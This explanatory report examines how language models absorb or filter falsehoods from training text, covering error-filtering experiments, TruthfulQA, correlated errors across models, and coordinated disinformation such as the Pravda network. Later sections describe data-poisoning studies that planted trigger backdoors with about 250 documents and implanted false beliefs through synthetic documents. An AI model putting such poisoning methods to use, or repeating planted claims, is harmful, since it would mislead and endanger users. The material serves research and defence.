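The training text in the main experiment contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version the errors were random. In the other they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Krestnikov then added up the probability the model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution his error generator could have produced, about 12 per problem on average, and measured the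 correct solution's share. A model that reproduced the proportions in the text would score 50%.

He repeated the test on a second set of texts, each giving either a right or a wrong solution. The table shows the correct solution's share. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count indicates its size.

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | Random errors, second set | One false rule, second set |
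|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

When the errors in the training text were random, the largest model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution. The smaller models' low scores don't mean they preferred wrong answers, because small models also assign probability to solutions that never appeared in training. In a related experiment with error-free text, a 3.5-million-parameter model assigned only 64% of the probability to the correct solution, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model.

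When the false solutions all followed one rule, the models showed no preference for the truth at any size. Some scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter and models give shorter strings more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the 86-million-parameter model scored 49.3%.

Krestnikov found the same thing in ordinary prose. He took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and made altered copies, consistently replacing every name, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on an equal mixture of the two favoured the original over the altered version in only 46–49% of new pairs.

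When one false rule was more common than the true one, the smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs if 60% of the text was false, and in 90% if 80% was. Random errors had much less effect. When each correct solution came with four different random errors, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36% of the probability, although only 20% of the solutions were correct.

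Models did favour the truth over one false rule, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. The correct solution received 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, but perhaps the false step clashed with the ordinary arithmetic around it. In another experiment, he added steps that checked the false answers against a different kind of problem, and models then favoured the correct solution in 60–71% of pairs. He did not repeat this with his stricter measure, but both results are tentative evidence that a falsehood is easier to filter out when it conflicts with other things in the text.

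### What the author withdrew

The first version of Krestnikov's paper argued that models prefer truth because it compresses better. Its evidence was a comparison of the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, which is biased toward the correct solution whenever there are several ways to be wrong. If a model gives the correct solution 50% probability and splits the rest evenly among ten wrong ones, the correct solution is ten times as likely as any one of them, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right.

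He then reran his two main arguments for compression with the fairer measure:

- In one experiment, the text used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the proportion of pairs in which the correct solution won from 47% to 79%. The correct solution's share of the probability barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%.
- In the other, a single false rule required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If models avoided whatever is costly to store, the more complicated rules should have lost more ground. Against just the wrong solution in the text, the correct one did rise from 55.6% to 71.8% at 86 million parameters. Against all the solutions the rule could have produced, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

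Krestnikov now treats compression as the idea that motivated his experiments, not as something they measured. He also withdrew his claims that the preference for truth appears at every size and that models favour consistent falsehoods.

A further experiment suggests that what matters is whether the model can predict the error. He trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on text in which half the solutions contained a wrong product. The conditions differed in how the text chose the wrong product:

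| How the text chose the wrong product | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a formula using every number in the problem, which the models failed to learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| By two or three digits in the problem, which they learned partly | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit in the problem, which they could learn | 43.1–44.7% |
| One false rule for every problem | 49.3–50.7% |
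| No wrong products | 96.4–99.0% |

The correct solution's share fell below half when errors depended on one visible digit, but this does not show that the models preferred the falsehood. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only the wrong one that the text would have used, the correct one still had a share of about 65% in the 474-million-parameter model. The share may have fallen below half because the models were less sure of their arithmetic, and the conditions also used different problems.

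All of these results except the Wikipedia test come from artificial mathematics, and an older model design with 413 million parameters showed almost no preference for truth (51.2%). But the distinction between predictable and unpredictable errors matters for testimony. A myth is a predictable error because people who believe it give the same wrong answer whenever the subject comes up. A lie that someone plants in the text is also predictable.

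### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of whether models repeat human misconceptions. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The paper calls a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if the text the model learned from makes that answer likely. The best model tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94%. These scores count "No comment" as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

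Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues expected this, because a model that predicts text better should also reproduce misconceptions better. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the questions' phrasing probably did not cause the trend. For about half of the test, they had dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which lowered its score. But another family of models, which they had not used to filter questions, showed the same trend.

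The trend did not last. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update by the test's creators, estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to human performance on a new version with two answers per question. Larger models now seemed to do better even with only pretraining, but models with only pretraining scored well below models of similar general ability that had also received post-training, in which developers train a model further towards the kind of answers they want. Much of the improvement therefore came from something other than predicting text.

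A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes signs of contamination, meaning that test material has leaked into the text that models learn from. The style of the answers also gives clues about which are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that measures features such as negations, hedging words and length. Without seeing the questions, it picked out the true answers in the new version with 68.9% accuracy. The number of negations was by far the most useful clue. Another team's language model reached 83%, also from the answers alone.

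For comparison, the top score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%. This is a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do, because the score came from a small model, Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, and may be from a different form of the test.

Some of these clues are legitimate, since the true answer to a question about a myth is often "no". But they can mislead anyone who uses the test to build a lie detector. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on TruthfulQA answers and tried them on new questions with the clues reversed. One classifier was right only 27% of the time, which is worse than chance. They released a cleaned set of 476 question pairs, on which the simple classifier does little better than chance. The cleaned set ranked 14 small and medium-sized models in nearly the same order as the full test, so TruthfulQA probably still measures something besides these clues,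 at least among weaker models.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

A language model predicts each answer from everything before it on the page, including signs of who is writing. If it instead reproduced only the overall proportions of claims in its training text, it would often give the popular wrong answer. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group writers with common features into "personas", some more truthful than others. A model could then apply a persona to subjects on which it had never seen those writers. The paper reports evidence for this in language models and in an artificial setup.

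Suppose that half the pages about medicine come from careful writers, who are right 95% of the time, and half from careless writers, who are right 45% of the time. Overall, 70% of the answers are right. If the first few lines of a page show that its writer is careful, the best prediction gives the true answer a probability of 95%. A language model makes this prediction without checking any medical claim, because it only has to learn which styles and claims occur together.

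Pretraining would separate the two personas without labeling either as truthful, much as the algorithms for combining annotators' labels can split annotators into groups without identifying which group is honest. Post-training on a fairly small number of known answers might then be enough to select the truthful persona, which could explain part of the gap on TruthfulQA between models with and without post-training. However, that persona would still make the mistakes that careful writers share. In 1940, for example, careful writers would have said that humans have 48 chromosomes, when the correct number is 46.

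### Learning which sources are reliable

A model would do better still if it learned how often each source is right, but pretraining makes this difficult. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models receive text from very different sources without any record of where it came from, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

Developers can add the missing source labels to training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address in front of it during most of pretraining. Models with up to 8 billion parameters learned more from the same amount of text, and adding an address to a prompt steered their behaviour. An address lets a model distinguish an encyclopedia from a gossip site, but it doesn't show which is right.

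A model can learn which sources are reliable if its corpus also contains evidence that confirms or contradicts their claims. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises experiments by Berglund and colleagues (2023) and Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), who trained models on claims from reliable and unreliable sources, along with data that confirmed the reliable sources' claims and contradicted the others. The models learned more from the reliable sources. This resembles checking sources against verified facts, and it works only if the confirming data are correct. If those data repeat an error the sources share, the model will learn more from the wrong sources.

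Existing models make little use of what they know about sources when they read a new claim. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models did not change their answers more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. The changes were very weakly related to both a source's popularity and its reliability, and slightly more to its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at weighing sources. Ignorance about the sources is only part of the reason, because the models' own ratings of them had a correlation of 0.41 with the researchers' benchmark ratings. It was also partly reasonable for the models to give the sources little weight, since they had only a user's word that the source had made the claim.

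Stating a source's reliability does not solve the problem either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions that came with a predictor's answer and its stated accuracy. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not move the models. If it is right 0% of the time, its answer must be wrong. Both models moved towards the predictor's answer in both cases, and a stated accuracy of 1% moved them more than 5% did.

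### What pretraining can correct

Models nevertheless reject many popular myths. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models about 50 myths, such as the belief that stress is the main cause of ulcers. The models accepted between 8% and 24% of them, while people accepted 51% and 63% in two sets of results.

Koopman and Zuccon could not determine why, because developers rarely disclose their training data. The text may have contained more refutations than endorsements, or developers may have selected better text and trained the models to answer carefully. But the myths had not disappeared from the models. When Koopman and Zuccon had each model write a passage supporting a myth and then gave it that passage to read, acceptance rose to between 41% and 65% in three of the four.

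Researchers had already refuted all of these myths in print, and TruthfulQA supports its answers with published sources. Good scores therefore show that a model has absorbed corrections that people wrote down. They are not evidence that it would correct an error nobody had noticed. A test of common misconceptions cannot include such errors, because the people writing it would share them.

Pretraining can filter out scattered mistakes, and it can pick up a correction that appears in enough of the text or comes from a recognisable kind of writer. It has no comparable way to correct a consistent error that careful writers share. Everything printed before 1956 includes Painter's remark that his clearest cells showed only 46 chromosomes, but training a model to predict all of that text would have done little to make it favour the remark over the consensus of 48.

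## Do several AI models count as several witnesses?

If someone checks a chatbot's answer against two others and all three agree, that is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent witnesses, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. A misconception common in that text can end up in all of the models, just as three raters who learned from one textbook will repeat its mistakes. Similar post-training methods may also push models from different companies towards the same answers.

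### Measuring shared mistakes

Accurate models often agree because both are right, so researchers measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They also calculate the correlation between the models' errors, which shows whether the models tend to fail on the same questions. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will fail on 1% of questions. If both fail on 5%, the correlation is (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.44.

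Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on two public sets of multiple-choice results. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. In the other set, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and two wrong models chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and found that the models' ratings differed from human ratings in similar ways.

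Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities. On the four-option questions, their regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. The increase on the other set was smaller, from about 40% to 45%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

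Models from different companies may not be independent witnesses. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Shared errors also matter when one model grades another, because the grader marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

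### Three forecasters and ten judges

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the three models counted as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters.

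Some outcomes may have appeared in the models' training text. Spiro therefore removed the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the correlation barely changed.

The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how many misconceptions the models share, because nobody can foresee every event. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, since they make the same error on every question. Some of the models' errors were avoidable, though. The Metaculus community's forecasts had about half their average squared error, although people could update their forecasts as news came in. All three models also overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't capture this because it measures only how errors vary around their average.

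*Agreement Overstates Evidence* studied models that judge which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers use such judgements to train other models, often keeping only the examples on which enough judges agree. The main panel of ten judges consisted of five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), each used with two different prompts. On 1,133 pairs of responses with reference answers, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

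Stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate but shared more of their errors. The table compares panels on the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five open-weight models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
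| Six stronger models and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The effective number measures the judges' independence, not their quality, so a panel with an effective number of 1.4 could easily outperform one with 3.8. The correlation of 0.56 is imprecise (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68) because each strong judge was wrong on only about 30 pairs.

### Letting the models vote

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. A majority vote among all 15 got only 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (A question that only one model missed cannot reveal any disagreement, so chance alone might produce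 a figure well above one third.)

The 98.4% is less impressive than it looks, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. A vote among independent models is a more useful comparison. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and if their errors had been independent, more than half would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The actual vote fell far short of that, but it still beat 11 of the 15 models, so voting could help someone who doesn't know which model is best.

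Manrique and colleagues conclude that no rule can recover the right answers without an answer key. But their evidence is a single majority vote, and other rules, such as choosing the surprisingly popular answer, might do better.

Voting has done little for accuracy on medical questions either. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among 12 models got 88.0% right, and the best single model got 88.3%. The best committee reached only 89.4%, even though the researchers picked it after seeing the results. *BioEVAL* (2026) reports a larger gain on 359 bioengineering questions, from 90.0% for the best model to 92.5% for a committee of five, but the researchers also picked that committee based on its results on those questions.

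### Hard questions or shared training?

Models can be wrong on the same questions without having learned the same mistakes. Suppose every model gets the easy half of the questions right and has an even chance of getting each of the others right. Each model is then wrong on a quarter of all questions. Even if two models answer the hard questions independently, both would be wrong on 12.5% of all questions, twice the rate expected if their errors were independent across the whole set. Their errors would have a correlation of one third.

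Some of the hardest questions about Colombian law fit this explanation. Several referred to a document that the models had not received, and one concerned a court ruling too recent to be in their training text. No other training data available at the time would have helped.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice data, giving each answer option of each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

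This does not prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same misconception, the wrong option will just look tempting. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by analysing only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training. The correlation between them almost vanished, then reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough account of hidden factors, such as difficulty, can explain any pattern of agreement. They could not tell whether the 71 models in the smaller set share errors for reasons other than difficulty. In the larger set, the models clustered by developer, and the researchers concluded that some of the dependence there is real.

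An outside measure of difficulty avoids part of this circularity. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used the open-weight judges' mistakes to estimate how hard each pair was, then adjusted the correlation between the stronger judges for that difficulty. The correlation stayed at about 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another, so difficulty for weaker models explains little of it. However, this test would miss questions that are hard only for strong models.

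Tempting answer options also can't explain shared errors on questions that have no options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* had 15 open-weight models estimate quantities. They all tended to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed this trend, different models' errors still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key were too rare to account for this, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training text or something about the questions.

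Although the cause of a shared error doesn't change how to count the models' votes, it matters when choosing a better panel of models. Models trained on different text might not share a misconception, but they would all still lack a document that nobody gave them.

### When pooling helps

Pooling answers works best when the wrong ones differ from each other. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition to four models from different companies. The most common of their four answers was right 70.0% of the time, while the most common of 32 answers from one model was right 43.3% of the time. Across Liu's tests, errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models from different companies. The study is a single-author preprint with a small set of problems. Liu also notes that when the models differ greatly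 in ability, a vote does not beat the strongest one.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* also found little benefit from asking one model repeatedly. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced the error by 1.7%, whereas averaging independent answers without a shared bias would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. When copies of a model debated for three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly fell.

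Liu also measured how far to trust the four models when they all agree:

| Questions | All four agree on the same wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| General knowledge, usually ten options (MMLU-Pro) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so the models rarely gave the same one. On science questions, they sometimes applied the same misleading convention, such as giving a result in the textbook's usual unit when the question required another.

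Testing models on questions with known answers can make their combined vote more accurate. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) combined seven models whose errors had a correlation of 0.285, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent models. On 555 questions, a plain vote got 88.6% right, while the best model alone got 95.3%. They then weighted each model's vote by the logarithm of its odds of being right, estimated from other questions. With weights based on overall accuracy, it would take six models like the weakest to outvote the best. The weighted vote got 96.2% right, about five more correct answers than the best model, so checking a sample of answers helped more than adding unweighted votes.

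### When models learn from models

Later models learn partly from earlier ones, because people publish what chatbots write and developers train models on other models' judgements. Suppose 55% of the human-written pages on some question give the same false answer. A model that reproduced these proportions would leave the mixture unchanged, but one that always gave its most probable answer would repeat the falsehood every time. If pages written by that second kind of model made up a fifth of the next model's training text on the question, the false share would rise to 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2, or 64%. A second round would raise it to 71%.

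The same process would strengthen a true answer that most people already give. If post-training had taught a model to reject a myth, the pages it wrote would dilute the myth.

Liu fine-tuned small models on answers that a panel of other models agreed on. This gave most of the improvement that training on known correct answers gives. But on graduate-level science questions, 23% of the panel's unanimous answers were wrong. A developer who kept only unanimous answers to such questions would still train the next model on consistent errors, which Krestnikov's small models could not filter out. Models can also learn from each other through pretraining on text that contains more and more model-written pages, which Liu did not test.

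Models' errors could also reach training data through people who consult a chatbot before they write. Spiro looked for signs of this influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts later moved towards the models' answers, but their movement towards the true outcomes explained this shift. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so people elsewhere may rely on chatbots more.

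Before ChatGPT, the community already tended to overestimate and underestimate the same subjects as the models did (correlation 0.87). Spiro takes this as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training text, though the comparison covers only five subject areas.

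## Can coordinated falsehoods change what AI systems assert?

Someone who coordinates a falsehood can make one source look like many unrelated ones and choose a subject with few other sources to contradict it. The misconceptions that people and chatbots pass on to later models usually spread without such planning. Experiments show that a few hundred planted documents can change how a fairly small model behaves, and that a model trained heavily on a plausible falsehood will keep asserting it when challenged. There is much less evidence that a real propaganda campaign has changed what a commercial model learns.

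### One actor posing as many

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied computer networks that keep copies of a file on several machines in case one is faulty or hostile. This protection fails if the machines are really one machine using several names. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack.

A member of such a network can learn about strangers from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from the word of other members. The only direct way for two strangers to prove that they are distinct is to do something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one computer needs for one. Douceur proved that, without a trusted authority, both tests and vouching have serious limits:

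- A test must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer to pass, so an attacker with ten times that computer's resources can pass as ten members.
- A member must test all newcomers at the same moment. Otherwise an attacker can pass under one name, free up its resources and return under another, as often as it likes.
- If newcomers can join on the word of any three members, an attacker with three identities inside can vouch for an unlimited number of new ones.
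- Honest members must also coordinate their tests with one another. If 1,000 of them test at different times and ten must vouch for each newcomer, even an attacker as weak as the weakest honest computer can establish 100 identities, by showing a different one to each group of ten.

He concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal and coordinated the members are.

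The web is a harder case than Douceur's networks because nobody tests new sites. Registries make sure that each web address is unique, but one owner can hold several addresses. Asking other sites whether a site is trustworthy has the same problem as asking Bill to confirm what Alice said, and the same person may run all of those sites.

### Two routes into an answer

A planted falsehood can reach a chatbot's answers through its training data. Whatever a model learns from planted pages stays in its parameters until further training changes it.

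The other route is retrieval. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and base the answer on the pages they find. A falsehood then only has to appear in that day's search results, even if it was absent from the model's training data. It can also disappear from the answers as soon as the search engine drops the page.

### Planting a behaviour

Data poisoning is the addition of harmful material to a model's training data. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 0.1% would be more than 150,000 documents.

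Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

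Poisoning succeeded with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The number of poisoned documents also mattered far more than their percentage in further experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. Training on more text therefore does not by itself make larger models safer.

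Souly and colleagues tested triggered behaviour rather than belief, so their result doesn't mean that 250 web pages can make a model assert a chosen falsehood. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training text, so nothing there contradicts the planted documents. A false claim usually has to compete with other pages on the same question. If a model simply reproduced the proportions in its text, 250 false pages would give the false answer a probability of about 2% on a question that 10,000 other pages answer correctly. With only 20 correct pages, the probability would be about 93%.

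It is also unclear whether the planted behaviour would last. When Souly and colleagues kept training models on clean text, the language-switching attack slowly weakened. They did not test whether the attacks would survive post-training, which every commercial chatbot goes through. They also point out that the attacker has to act first, so developers can then inspect the data and the finished model.

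### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, a team including the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann tested something closer to ordinary false claims. They added false information about some medical concepts to The Pile, a public collection of training text, and left other concepts alone for comparison. According to a summary by AHRQ, a US health agency, even a small amount of misinformation could produce models that endanger patients. AMPLYFI's *Data poisoning* (2025) reports that 0.001% of the training data was enough.

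The attack is larger than that percentage suggests. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, 0.001% of the training text would be about 1,500 documents of the length they used, six times the 250 they used to plant a trigger.

The study's supplement lists how often each medical concept appears in The Pile. Depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common, and the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. By the arithmetic above, a campaign about a rarely mentioned drug would need far fewer pages than one about blood pressure.

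The researchers also proposed a defence that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This works however a falsehood got into the answer. But it can check only claims that the graph covers, and it would miss an error that the graph also contains.

### How firmly models hold implanted facts

A model may repeat a planted claim when asked directly but drop it as soon as someone objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how much implanted claims behave like facts a model learned normally, because developers might want to control what a model believes for safety reasons.

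For each of 24 false claims, researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all describing a world in which the claim was true. This was in effect a coordinated campaign with a single author and thousands of apparent sources. They found that the variety of documents was a major reason the models applied a claim so widely. Training on paraphrases of a single text worked less well.

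One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained model used 450°F when writing code for a smart oven, and the claim affected its estimates of a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Most implanted claims persisted even when the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Having a smaller reasoning model think longer made almost no difference.

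The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also looked inside a smaller model, using a probe, a simple classifier that tries to separate true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. The probe's success depended on how plausible the claim was:

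| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probe tell it from true statements? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event within the period of its training text | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
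| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The probe may have recognised some claims by quirks of the artificial documents, so a "yes" does not prove that the model treated the claim as false.

These results fit the tentative evidence from Krestnikov's experiments that a falsehood is easier to filter out when it conflicts with other things in the text. Propaganda about recent events usually conflicts with little that a model has already learned. A claim that a minister stole money or that a general died in a missile strike doesn't contradict any law of physics, and it may be newer than most of the training text.

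However, a real campaign would have much less influence over training. Half the documents in Slocum and colleagues' training runs supported the false claim, whereas a campaign's pages would be a tiny part of a web-sized collection. Slocum and colleagues also implanted the claims after post-training, while a campaign's pages would normally enter before it.

Slocum and colleagues compared this training with telling the model in its instructions that a claim was true. Models told this way also used the claim in tasks, but often abandoned it under pressure. Models may also abandon a falsehood from a retrieved web page under pressure, though the comparison is loose because a search result does not have the same authority as a developer's instructions.

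### The Pravda network

The best-known real campaign is a group of websites called the Pravda network. According to eNCA's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*, it began in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* counts 150 sites in the network, many named after Ukrainian cities and regions as if they were local news outlets. This is a Sybil attack on readers, since sites that seem to report from different places all draw on the same stories.

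The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". UTS (2025), an Australian university, quotes his later claim that his websites had already "infected" about 35% of the world's artificial intelligence. Dougan has an interest in seeming influential, so his claims are weak evidence that the effort worked.

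Three audits in 2025 tested how far Russian material reached chatbots' answers:

- Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the network, in innocent, leading and malicious styles.
- Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland.
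- Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, each in five languages.

| Audit | Answers | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 450 | Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | Answers that supported a false claim | 5% |
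| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | Answers that cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | Answers that cited any source linked to the Russian state | 18% |

### Why the audits disagree

Different counting methods may explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not separating chatbots that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. In an earlier NewsGuard audit of another Russian network, described in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, 152 of 570 answers repeated a false claim without a disclaimer and 29 repeated it with one. Including the answers with disclaimers raises the rate from 26.7% to 31.75%. If the later audit counted the same way, disclaimers would explain only a small part of the gap.

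The type of question mattered more. Alyukov and colleagues used five questions from the NewsGuard report, three general ones such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?", and five about details that only Pravda sites had covered, such as whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in the city of Sumy. The general questions produced no links to Pravda sites in 96 answers, the NewsGuard questions produced 14 in 160, and the questions about details only Pravda sites had covered produced 20 in 160.

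But the choice of topics cannot account for the whole gap. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Even if all 21 had been replies to the NewsGuard questions, the rate for those questions would be 13%, far below NewsGuard's 33%. The remaining difference could come from NewsGuard's leading and malicious wording, which Alyukov and colleagues say was designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters, or from its wider choice of chatbots. Companies may also have corrected their systems after NewsGuard's report appeared in March, several weeks before Alyukov and colleagues ran their test. These explanations are hard to separate because NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions or its rules for classifying answers, an omission that Alyukov and colleagues criticise.

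Maristany de las Casas measured how the wording of a question affects the sources chatbots cite. They cited sources linked to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for one. An answer that cites such a source doesn't necessarily repeat a falsehood, since a Russian government statement can be good evidence of what the government says. His audit found only two links to the Pravda network.

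### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have written little. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds only poor sources. Pravda links appeared almost only in answers on subjects the mainstream press had not covered. If Russia had successfully "groomed" the models by flooding the web, they argue, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. On widely covered subjects, many reliable pages were available and the chatbots didn't repeat the false claims.

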